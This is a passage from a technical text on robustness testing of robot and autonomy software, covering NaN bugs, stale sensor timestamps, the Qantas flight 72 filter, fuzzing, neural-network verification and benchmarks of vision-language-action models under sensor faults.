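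Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on single values, such as rejecting infinite or negative numbers, would have prevented 58 bugs, and that checks that compare values, such as an array's stated size with its height times its width, would have prevented another 40. Neither kind of check would have prevented the remaining 14. This is a strong argument for adding the checks, but it doesn't mean that they would prevent seven out of eight failures in the field, because ASTAA injects exceptional values and so mostly finds bugs that rejecting those values would prevent.

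### A speed that is not a number

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from undefined operations such as 0 ÷ 0. A robot that calculates its speed as distance divided by time can produce a NaN if it stands still and two messages carry the same timestamp.

Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to something gives the answer "false". One robot in the ASTAA project had a speed check that worked roughly like this:

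```
if speed > limit:
    slow_down()
```

When the speed was NaN, the comparison was false, the robot never slowed down, and it accelerated indefinitely. Reversing the check fixes this:

```
if not (speed <= limit):
    slow_down()
```

For ordinary numbers the two versions do the same thing. For NaN, the second one slows the robot.

NaN also spreads, because any arithmetic with it gives NaN. Suppose a filter calculates its new estimate as 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the latest reading. After one NaN reading, every later estimate is NaN, even if the sensor has recovered. Testers should therefore keep the robot running after the fault ends. They should also check how their own oracle handles NaN, because if it reports a failure only when the robustness margin is below zero, a run with a NaN margin passes.

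### An old reading with a new timestamp

The warehouse robot from the earlier examples must stop if its rangefinder delivers no new reading for 0.2 seconds. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s, and the rangefinder hangs just after measuring 1.5 metres. The driver software keeps fetching that value from the sensor's memory and publishing it ten times a second.

| Time (s) | True distance (m) | Published distance (m) | Age since measurement (s) | Age since publication (s) |
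|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If the timestamp records when the sensor took the measurement, the robot starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and stops 0.8 metres from the obstacle. If the driver instead stamps each message with its publication time, the reading always looks new, and the robot hits the obstacle after 1.5 seconds.

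A counter that the sensor itself increases with each measurement would expose the problem, as would a comparison with the wheel sensors. Rejecting repeated values would not be a good fix, because a stationary robot should get the same reading every time.

Dictionary-based testing can easily miss this fault. One of ASTAA's rules could hold a field at a fixed value while the timestamps advance, but a dictionary of exceptional values would not include an ordinary distance like 1.5 metres. Hutchison and colleagues also usually left timestamps alone, because modules mostly rejected messages with altered timestamps before those messages reached deeper code. That was a sensible way to find more bugs, but testers need separate tests for timing. The simplest test saves a real reading during the run and publishes it again with new timestamps.

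### RIOT, from a broken module to the whole robot

Testing one module in isolation is much faster than running a whole robot, and more than half of the bugs ASTAA found came from such tests. But developers then don't know which failures could happen in use. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with RIOT, which starts inside the software and works outwards. The researchers demonstrated it on the Husky, a wheeled robot that plans and follows a path.

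1. **Break a unit.** RIOT replays recorded messages to a single module and injects exceptional values until the module fails. On the Husky, it made the path-planning module crash.
2. **Minimise the failing input.** It removes messages and keeps each removal if the crash still occurs. This cut a few thousand messages to one, an update to the robot's map. Further tests showed that only two fields, x and y, mattered, and that the module crashed when x times y was negative or very large.
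3. **Find which outside inputs reach those fields.** RIOT varies each external input and checks statistically whether the internal fields behave differently from when that input is fixed. The robot's velocity and its destination both affected x and y.
4. **Activate the failure in the whole system.** An optimiser changes the external inputs to bring x and y closer to the values that cause the crash. It found that destinations in a strip along the lower edge of the map crashed the module.

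These destinations are ordinary coordinates, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not contain them. Katz and colleagues estimate that random fuzzing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, but that figure depends on the range of destinations the fuzzer draws from. The strip is 200 units wide and 20 deep. If the map is as deep as it is wide, the strip covers a tenth of it, and a fuzzer that drew destinations only from the map would need just 22 tests for the same chance. Both figures apply only if the tester already knows to vary the destination, and finding that out is probably RIOT's more useful contribution.

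The demonstration also required a change to the Husky's software, which the researchers mention in a footnote. The software normally ignores map updates and uses complete maps instead, so they modified it to use the updates. Without this change, no external input can trigger the crash. The experiment shows that the four steps work together, but it did not reveal a way to crash an unmodified Husky.

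### Why many failures never reach the actuator

A unit failure may be harmless because the rest of the system never uses the faulty path, as in the unmodified Husky. In other systems, an earlier module may never produce the bad value, or a range check may remove it. Redundant sensors may correct it, as LiDAR data corrected the camera's mistakes in Apollo. A later limit may cap the resulting command, or the control loop may correct a brief error before the machine has moved far.

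Developers can use this to decide which bugs to fix first, but closing a bug report just because the input seems impossible is risky. In one robot, ASTAA found an input that set the arm's angle to an unlimited negative value, which could make the arm hit the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the same bug and seriously damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

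Moving code to a new machine can also expose it to inputs that were not possible on the old one. Kropp and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its inertial navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, failed under flight conditions that the older rocket had not encountered. RIOT's search is similarly limited, because the optimiser may miss a way to trigger a failure from outside.

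### Qantas flight 72

The flight computers of the Qantas A330 that pitched down in 2008 had a filter that removed almost all the false angle-of-attack spikes from a faulty reference unit. The ATSB's final report explains how some got through.

The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. The usual defence against a faulty sensor is to take the middle of three values. Here, however, flying slightly sideways could mislead both right-hand sensors, which would then outvote the correct one on the left. That is why the computers averaged two sensors, 1 (left) and 2 (right), and used the middle value only as a check. The computers read the sensors every 40 milliseconds and followed two rules:

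- If any sensor differed too much from the middle value for more than one second, they ignored the air data from its reference unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next sample without comparing the sensors or limiting how much the value could jump.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with this sequence:

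| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | a spike shorter than 1 s, then correct data | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | a second spike of 50.6° | 26° |
| after 1.6 s | 2.3° | a gradual fall from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the first rule never applied. The second spike was present when the computers accepted a sample unchecked, and its average with the correct 2.3° from sensor 2 was about 26°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° nose-down.

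The command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The second spike accounts for only about 0.4 seconds of that. The value then returned to 2.3° slowly because of a limit on how fast it could change, which normally softened sudden errors.

Redundant computers give little protection against a mistake in software they share. A second flight computer took over the elevators, but it followed the same rules, and less than three minutes later it responded to further spikes by commanding another, smaller pitch-down.

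### Why testing missed the two spikes

Airbus added the 1.2-second memory after a problem on a test flight. It had first used the A320's method, which had no such memory. On the flight, in December 1991, both right-hand sensors of an A340 were briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the left-hand sensor, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the method and set the memory to 1.2 seconds, which it considered the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring.

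Airbus then repeated the safety assessment, simulations and tests. According to Airbus, its engineers considered a steadily drifting sensor and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the new method could handle any failure of one unit. The only dangerous case they identified was two units failing at the same time, which they expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The reference unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated, unflagged spikes as a possible failure, and Airbus knew of spikes only as isolated events.

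The testing therefore lacked a fault model with two spikes. With one, random testing could have found the problem quickly. For example, if the second spike lasts 0.4 seconds and starts at a random moment within ten seconds of the start of the first, it is present at the 1.2-second mark in 4% of runs.

A real occurrence of the same fault didn't expose the weakness either. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft caused false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. Under DO-178B, an aviation software standard published in December 1992, developers should determine the possible failure modes of incoming data. The standard doesn't specify which kinds to consider, so engineers still have to identify cases like the second spike themselves.

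### What code coverage shows

Code coverage measures the share of a program's lines or branches that tests have run. It is most useful when it is low, because it then shows that some code, such as the code that handles a lost sensor, may be untested.

High coverage is much weaker evidence. Two tests would probably run every branch of the A330's filter in the simplified form that the ATSB describes: one with a single short spike and one with an error lasting more than a second. The aircraft would pass both. The failure depended on the time between two spikes, which coverage doesn't measure.

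Coverage also can't reveal missing code. The faulty speed check above has two branches, so one test above the limit and one below it give 100% coverage, even though the check has no code to handle NaN. *Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post from the researchers behind Ballista and ASTAA, argues that robustness testing is useful because it often finds such missing code.

The two methods still complement each other. About 5% of the ASTAA bugs appeared without altered data, typically because of a wrong configuration or an outdated library call. Hutchison and colleagues suspect that their tests ran code that ordinary tests had never reached. A coverage report could have identified such code.

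### Fuzzing drone autopilots and robot middleware

A fuzzer for a flying or driving machine can use the machine's movement as feedback. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes how RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control parameters and looks for unstable motion to find settings that the software should have rejected. The survey also covers the robot-software fuzzers ROZZ and RoboFuzz, which can vary both the values and the timing of inputs. One group used RoboFuzz to inject false distance readings that were plausible for the robot's current state and surroundings. This approach suits faults like the stale 1.5-metre reading, which a fixed dictionary misses.

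Testing mode switching depends more on sequences of events than on unusual input values. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents SaFUZZ, which looks for faulty changes of mode and state in drones. The researchers applied it to Drone Response, a system that flies drones with the PX4 autopilot, and examined 11 suspected faults in the logs with the system's lead architect. Seven were real mode or state failures in Drone Response, and one was a fault in PX4. The other three were false alarms, which occurred because the oracle lacked a rule that several different commands for holding position put PX4 in the same mode. Testers who fuzz mode changes should therefore expect to correct their description of the modes as they test.

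*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) looks at commands instead of sensor data. It searches the source code of PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, for suspicious handling of mission commands, then runs each suspected case to confirm it. A PX4 mission can include a command that forces the drone to disarm, which switches off its motors, and an ArduPilot mission can include a debugging command that halts the autopilot process. A test suite that altered only sensor readings would not find either problem.

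Bad settings also cause problems. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier study that sorted 569 bugs in Pixhawk-based autopilots and ArduPilot into eight categories. These include wrong parameter limits, such as limits that allow negative values, and mistakes in formulas and initialisation.

### Unsupervised testing of a convoy

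*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, University of Michigan, 2026) combines message interception with a genetic algorithm. "Unsupervised" means that the process needs little manual work once it is running. The tool alters ROS messages or network packets without changing the vehicle's software. It varies the scenario and the fault together, scores each run against one without a fault, and favours tests that are severe and differ from each other. The comparison lets it distinguish a vehicle that finishes normally from one that barely finishes.

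Hickey and Vlahopoulos tried the tool on a simulated military convoy in which one vehicle follows another. The tool blocked the follower's GPS data, shifted its reported position by a fixed distance, or made the position drift. In the resulting failures, the follower fell too far behind, left its path, ran out of time or finished in poor condition. They report that the tool's search found many more failures than random injection did.

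In the last round of the search, an offset of as little as 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, caused a failure. The drift keeps adding to the offset, and after a minute the position would be wrong by 7.1 metres, so 1.1 metres is not the limit of the error the vehicle can tolerate. To turn the result into a requirement, engineers would need to know the total error at the moment of failure, and whether the follower had other data, such as wheel speed or the distance to the leader, from which its software could have detected the drift.

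## Testing learned policies and vision-language-action models

A learned policy's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of parameters set during training, so developers cannot repair it by changing one line of code, as they can with a missing NaN check. Testers can still measure how its actions change when its inputs change, and for small networks they can sometimes prove a limit on that change. With either method, they also have to examine sequences of decisions, because each action affects the next input.

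### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and its policy steers it back towards the centre line. A camera fault pushes it 1 cm further to the left at every step. If eₖ is its offset from the centre line in centimetres, then

eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + 1,

where a is the share of the old offset that remains after the policy has steered. When the fault ends, the 1 disappears from the formula. The table shows a fault of five steps, followed by 15 steps with correct images.

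| a | Offset after 5 faulty steps | Offset 15 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 1.0 | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.1 | 6.1 cm | 25.5 cm |

For a learned policy, the value of a can change during the run. If the robot always stayed near the centre in the training data, the policy may steer well there and badly elsewhere. Suppose a is 0.9 for offsets up to 5 cm and 1.1 beyond that. After six faulty steps, the robot is 4.7 cm from the centre and recovers. After seven, it is 5.2 cm away and keeps drifting, even though the camera works again. Testing only five-step faults would not reveal this problem.

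Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of familiar situations. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a run of 100 steps. If the first mistake instead leads to unfamiliar situations where every later action is wrong, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the run doubles the first average but nearly quadruples the second.

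Late readings can make a policy unstable even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a robot's camera works and, at each step, its policy corrects the robot's position by 80% of the offset it observes. The robot has been 5 cm off centre for a while when the policy takes over.

| Age of the reading | Offset at steps 0 to 8 (cm) |
|---|---|
| current | 5.0, 1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
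| 1 step | 5.0, 1.0, −3.0, −3.8, −1.4, 1.6, 2.8, 1.4, −0.8 |
| 2 steps | 5.0, 1.0, −3.0, −7.0, −7.8, −5.4, 0.2, 6.4, 10.8 |

When its readings are two steps old, the policy keeps correcting an offset that no longer exists, and the swings grow. An open-loop replay would not show them, as with Ingenuity's sixth flight.

### Altered observations in an unchanged world

Researchers usually describe a policy's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, rewards, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step:

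1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary replaces the observation with ν(s), which it chooses from a set B(s) of permitted alterations.
3. The policy chooses an action a based on ν(s).
4. The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state.

If a rangefinder reports 1.5 metres when the wall is 1.0 metre away, the robot acts on 1.5 but has only 1.0 metre to stop. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this sensor error from the "robust" Markov decision process, in which the world's transition probabilities change. On an icy floor, for example, the robot may measure the distance correctly and still slide into the wall. A policy trained for slippery floors may not have learned to cope with a bad rangefinder.

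The set B(s) is the fault model. Testers can evaluate a policy by the lowest expected reward that any adversary can cause within this set, or by the average reward when the alterations are random. These two values can differ greatly. For example, suppose the corridor robot has a = 0.9 and 8 cm of free space on each side, and the error pushes it 1 cm to the left or right at each step. An adversary that always chooses left makes it hit the wall after 16 steps. If a coin toss decides the direction, the offset has a standard deviation of 2.3 cm and reaches 8 cm in fewer than one step in a thousand.

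Random tests suit noise that varies independently from one reading to the next. Worst-case tests are useful for ordinary faults as well as spoofing, because a crooked camera mount also skews the robot's actions in the same direction at every step. Testing with independent random noise would badly understate the effect of that fault, so testers should include persistent errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training, a standard remedy for image classifiers, was ineffective on many control tasks. They instead added a term to the training objective that makes the policy's actions less sensitive to altered observations. This greatly improved the performance of several kinds of policy under strong attacks, and in some environments it also improved performance without an attack. However, testing with an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because a stronger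 adversary may find a more damaging sequence of altered observations.

### Closed-loop results for noise, delay and dropout

Many recent closed-loop results for learned robot policies come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as an instruction to pick up a can of soup. LIBERO has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and policies are usually scored by the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

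Image noise can have little effect on a policy up to a certain level and then a very large one. *StableVLA* (2026) reports that one model completed 80.0% of its tasks on the Spatial suite with clean images, 50.2% with Gaussian noise at severity 3, and 0.6% at severity 4. A second model completed 90.4%, 89.2% and 67.8% at severities 3, 4 and 5. On the Object suite, it fell from 88.6% to 56.4% to 21.2% across the same severities. Testing at one severity level or on one type of task is therefore not enough to rank two policies.

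*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) specifies its noise as a standard deviation of 0.20 for each pixel rather than as a severity label, so a tester can compare the value with the measured noise of a real camera. It also represents a catastrophic sensor failure with a black square in the image.

Readings of the robot's own joints and gripper can matter more than images. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a policy with fewer than a million parameters, small enough to be of interest for edge devices. The experiment replaced some of the observations that the policy uses to correct its predictions with ones from an unrelated attempt. The substituted values were realistic, so a range check would have accepted them. Replacing half of the images changed success by less than five percentage points on the three suites with short tasks. Replacing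 a quarter of the joint and gripper readings lowered success by 5.7 points on Spatial, 4.4 on Goal and 49.7 on Object.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models with delayed and dropped actions, among other perturbations. Each model's robustness score appears to be the share of its normal success that remains under perturbation. The average score was 47.7% when actions were delayed and 70.2% when some were dropped. All seven models scored between 42.3% and 58.8% under delay. Overall scores across all perturbations ranged from 50.2% to 64.6%, and the models ranked differently than in clean tests.

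These faults affect the commands instead of the sensor data, but the result for delay probably applies to late images too. If a policy has no memory, an action that arrives two steps late is the same action it would have chosen from an image two steps old. The smaller loss from missing commands is weak evidence that these policies tolerate missing images, because an arm that misses a command may pause and then receive one based on a fresh image, whereas a policy that misses an image may keep acting on the old one. It is also weak evidence about drones, which don't pause in mid-air when they miss a command.

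### Proving a limit on one decision

Closed-loop tests cover only the inputs that testers try. Formal verification of a neural network is an attempt to prove that the network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given range.

Suppose a very small network receives a scaled distance reading x and outputs a braking command

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The correct sensor reading is 0.7, but the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1. The braking command f(x) must exceed 0.5, so the verifier has to prove that f(x) > 0.5 for every reading x from 0.6 to 0.8.

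The simplest method calculates the range of each part separately:

- 2x − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
- 1 − x lies between 0.2 and 0.4.
- Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and their sum lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

This range includes values below 0.5, so the result is inconclusive. The lower bound of 0.4 is too low because it adds the smallest values of 2x − 1 and 1 − x, which occur at different readings (x = 0.6 and x = 0.8, respectively).

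A tighter analysis keeps both terms as expressions in x. Since both are positive throughout the range, f(x) = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. The true range of the output is therefore 0.6 to 0.8, which proves that the requirement is met.

Verifiers can also improve simple bounds by splitting the input range, a method called branch and bound:

| Input range | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
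| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

All three lower bounds exceed 0.5, so the proof is complete. This works well for one input, but an image has thousands of inputs, and each range we halve doubles the number of pieces.

Verification becomes harder when the input to a ReLU can be positive or negative. If x ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.6. The verifier can then replace ReLU(2x − 1) with a straight line that is never above it, α(2x − 1), where α is any number from 0 to 1. This gives

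f(x) ≥ α(2x − 1) + (1 − x).

The lowest value of the right-hand side is 0.2 when α = 0 and 0.4 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum. A real network has thousands of such α values to choose. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good values, and splits the problem further if the bounds remain too loose.

### Verification tools in 2026

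Verification teams compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, up from 16 benchmarks in 2025. Each instance combines a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it can't decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

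α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 instances solved (94%). Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. PyRAT was third with 2,679. The results depend heavily on the type of network and the size of the permitted change:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Permitted change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
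| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | camera moves of, for example, 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | one pixel up to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | brightness changes of 1 to 15 levels | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | brightness changes of 1 level | 123 of 200 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but the 36 answers it gave on traffic-sign properties were all counterexamples, and no other tool proved a traffic-sign property either.

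The vision transformers are the closest of these networks to those in vision-language-action models, but OpenVLA, a common vision-language-action model, has about seven billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many. The transformers' designers removed layers and attention heads to make verification easier. The indoor benchmark also moves the camera by only a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a person would move it by bumping its mount.

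Verifiers can have bugs too. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The organisers can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances with easily found counterexamples. ACT's transformer result therefore needs independent confirmation. In total, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and Vibecheck and PyRAT never did.

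Rounding can also make a proof and a counterexample contradict each other. The rules gave full points to a counterexample that broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but didn't count it against another tool's proof. On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties and found violations of the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations. At least one property therefore earned points both as proved and as violated, probably because the violation was within the tolerance. Engineers can avoid relying on such borderline results by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need. They also have to check whether the proof covers the compressed, lower-precision network that runs on the device.

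### From one decision to a whole run

A proof about one decision covers a set of inputs, but the resulting action may take the robot outside that set. Suppose a verifier proves that the corridor policy removes at least 10% of any offset up to 5 cm. If the camera fault also pushes the robot 1 cm to the left at each step, the offset can exceed 5 cm at the seventh step, and the proof then no longer applies.

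Extending the proof to 10 cm solves the problem. From any offset of up to 10 cm, the next offset is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 cm, so the robot can never leave the range that the proof covers. Engineers call such a range an invariant set. Finding one requires both the network and a model of how the robot moves, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

If no invariant set is available, a tool can calculate, step by step, all the states the system could reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 simulated systems, from a swinging pendulum to a docking spacecraft. All four proved that a car with a small neural network would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front braked. The slowest tool took about three seconds to prove this.

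A quadrotor was much harder to verify. Its network has three layers of 64 neurons and updates the commands every 0.1 seconds. The tools had to prove that the drone reaches a target height and stays there within a five-second run, from any starting position and velocity within ±0.4 of zero on each axis. CORA needed 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour after dividing the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each range was made 100 times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

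This is difficult because the tool has to enclose all possible states at each step, and any excess in that enclosure becomes part of the input to the next step. On the docking spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew until it was useless, and no tool solved that benchmark. None of the 12 systems has a network with more than about a thousand neurons, so this kind of proof is not currently feasible for a policy that steers from ordinary camera images.

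The timing of the control loop also affects the result. For a single pendulum, three tools modeled the network as updating its command at fixed intervals and proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation. A proof about a robot should therefore use the update interval that its onboard computer achieves.

These benchmarks allow for uncertainty about the system's starting state, but the network receives the true state at each sampling time. To cover sensor error, engineers would have to add a range of possible errors to the network's input at every step, which makes the enclosures grow faster. Training the policy on whole sets of possible states can help. For a simulated robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a policy trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

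### Moved cameras and unfamiliar starting positions

For vision-language-action (VLA) models, testers must therefore rely on trials. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of the objects. *See What Matters* (2026) describes how these divide into 21 more specific changes at several levels of difficulty. For example, the camera changes alter distance, position and orientation, and random changes to the joint angles alter the starting pose.

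Fei and colleagues tested ten models or model versions. The table shows the success rates in percent for five of them and the average for all ten.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
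| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 50.8 |

A new starting pose is an out-of-distribution input, not a sensor fault. A moved camera can be either, because the mount may have been knocked or the camera may have been deliberately installed elsewhere.

Having a second camera helped somewhat. The tests moved only the camera that films the whole scene, so OpenVLA-OFT could still use the one on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues also replaced all images with black frames, and success fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks.

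Other results suggest that the models had partly memorised the tasks. Their success fell sharply when the target object was in a new place. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with an empty instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success was close to zero, and the arm often moved toward the original object. A model like this may appear to tolerate a corrupted instruction because it hardly uses the instruction.

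Newer models do better, but not on every kind of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across the benchmark and 96.2% for new starting poses, but only 60.9% for moved cameras, where the best competing model scored 75.8%. The policy that *RoboSeed* (2026) tested without extra training scored 80.0% overall, 65.7% with moved cameras and 60.8% from new starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% with moved cameras and 66.0% from new starting poses. The models had different training, so these figures are not a fair ranking of the methods. Still, moved cameras remained a weakness even after scores for other changes had passed 90%.

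### Policies that ignore a sensor

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) added errors to the robot-state readings, which tell a model where the arm and gripper are. At the harshest level, with position noise of 5 cm and orientation noise of 8 degrees, two models, NORA and MolmoAct, scored exactly the same as without noise because their software never passes these readings to the network.

The benchmark also tests how models that receive the readings respond to noise in them. At the first step, the camera images are the same with and without noise, so any change in the first action beyond the model's usual random variation must come from the altered readings. For π0.5, the change was no larger than that random variation. For OpenVLA-OFT, it was about 7% of the size of a typical action. X-VLA, which commands absolute hand positions and so needs the hand's current position, reacted much more strongly, and its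 success rate fell by about 20 percentage points.

A high score in this test can therefore mean that a model barely uses the sensor. Such a model is safe from faults in that sensor but depends more on its cameras. Testers should find out which inputs a policy uses before calling it robust to errors in one of them.

The results appear to conflict with *LIBERO-MOR*, in which noise in the gripper's pose was the second most harmful change. All seven models did worse, with an average score of 39.1%. If that noise affected only the pose reading, all seven would have to depend heavily on that reading. The noise may also have been larger or disturbed the movement itself. Until the two benchmarks test the same models with the same noise, neither result gives a general limit. For one policy and one set of tasks, *LIBERO-RIG* found that noise below 5 mm did no visible harm and that 2 cm halved the success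 rate.

These LIBERO figures come from simulated arms, and they are weak evidence of how the models would perform on edge hardware, because the simulator normally waits until the model has chosen an action. Around a real arm, objects may move while the model is choosing, and many of the models that Xu and colleagues timed on a Jetson AGX Thor were too slow for a 50-millisecond action cycle. In these tests, a moved camera stays in its new position for the whole task, so the scores don't show what happens if a knock shifts it halfway through.

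Like FADE's violation counts, success rates don't separate safe failures from dangerous ones. An arm that stops when its cameras go black counts as a failure, just like one that knocks over a glass, so testers also have to record speed, contact and distance to people. The results apply poorly to drones and cars, which often can't stop and wait without creating a new danger.

### Language models that read sensor values as text

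Some agents use a language model to choose their next step. Software turns the sensor data into text such as "front distance 1.5 m, measured 0.1 s ago", and the model outputs a command or calls a tool that carries out the step.

There is little published evidence on how language-model agents handle faulty sensor data supplied as text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reviews the testing of language-model agents more broadly, with examples from programming and office work. It reports that only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects check qualities such as security, speed or resilience, and most of those concern security. Tests of partial failures, such as a tool that doesn't respond, are even rarer, partly because few agent frameworks let testers inject faults. The closest work it describes either applies infrastructure faults to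 single agents or classifies the faults that can occur among several agents. An agent that passes those infrastructure tests might still fail to stop a robot when its rangefinder freezes.

Testers can adapt the fault models for ordinary sensors to text by removing the distance, repeating an old distance while increasing its stated age, or replacing the number with "nan". Text also allows errors that a numerical policy with fixed inputs would not encounter, such as a missing unit. Metamorphic relations can reveal some of these problems. For example, the agent should choose the same action whether the distance is "1.5 m" or "150 cm", and whatever the order of the sensor readings.

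The test has to continue after the sensor recovers, because the model's earlier conclusions may still be in its context. If one false reading leads it to write "the path ahead is clear", that sentence can influence later decisions even when new readings show a wall. Huo and colleagues describe such cascades in software agents, where an early misunderstanding may become visible only dozens of steps later. They therefore recommend recording the whole trajectory: what the agent observed, its stated reasoning, the tools it called and what happened next. For a robot, the record should also include the original sensor values, so that developers can tell a bad reading from a bad conversion into text.

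### Why one run is not enough

A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same text can lead to different commands. Some VLA models also choose their actions partly at random. Huo and colleagues point out that a test can then pass once and fail the next time, even with the same software.

Suppose an agent fails to stop in 10% of runs with a frozen rangefinder. A single run would miss this failure 90% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Comparisons also need repeated runs. If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs with a working sensor and 15 of 20 with a frozen one, chance could easily explain the difference.

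The *RoboSeed* evaluation ran each of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus once. The 1,599 runs with moved cameras give an average accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points (a 95% margin), but they provide almost no information about how reliably the policy handles any particular camera position. A tester would have to run the same position many times to measure that.

Fixing the random seed, or always taking the most likely word, makes a run easier to reproduce. That helps with debugging, but it tests only one of the responses the agent could give in normal use. An agent that chooses at random when deployed should be tested with the same random choice.

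The oracle must also allow for harmless variation. A robot may go around a pallet on either side, so comparing its route with one stored route would cause false alarms. A better specification sets strict limits for every run, such as staying at least 0.3 metres from people, and a minimum success rate for the task, such as reaching the shelf in 95% of runs. The average distance from people would be a poor substitute for the strict limit, because it could stay high over many runs even if one ended in a collision.

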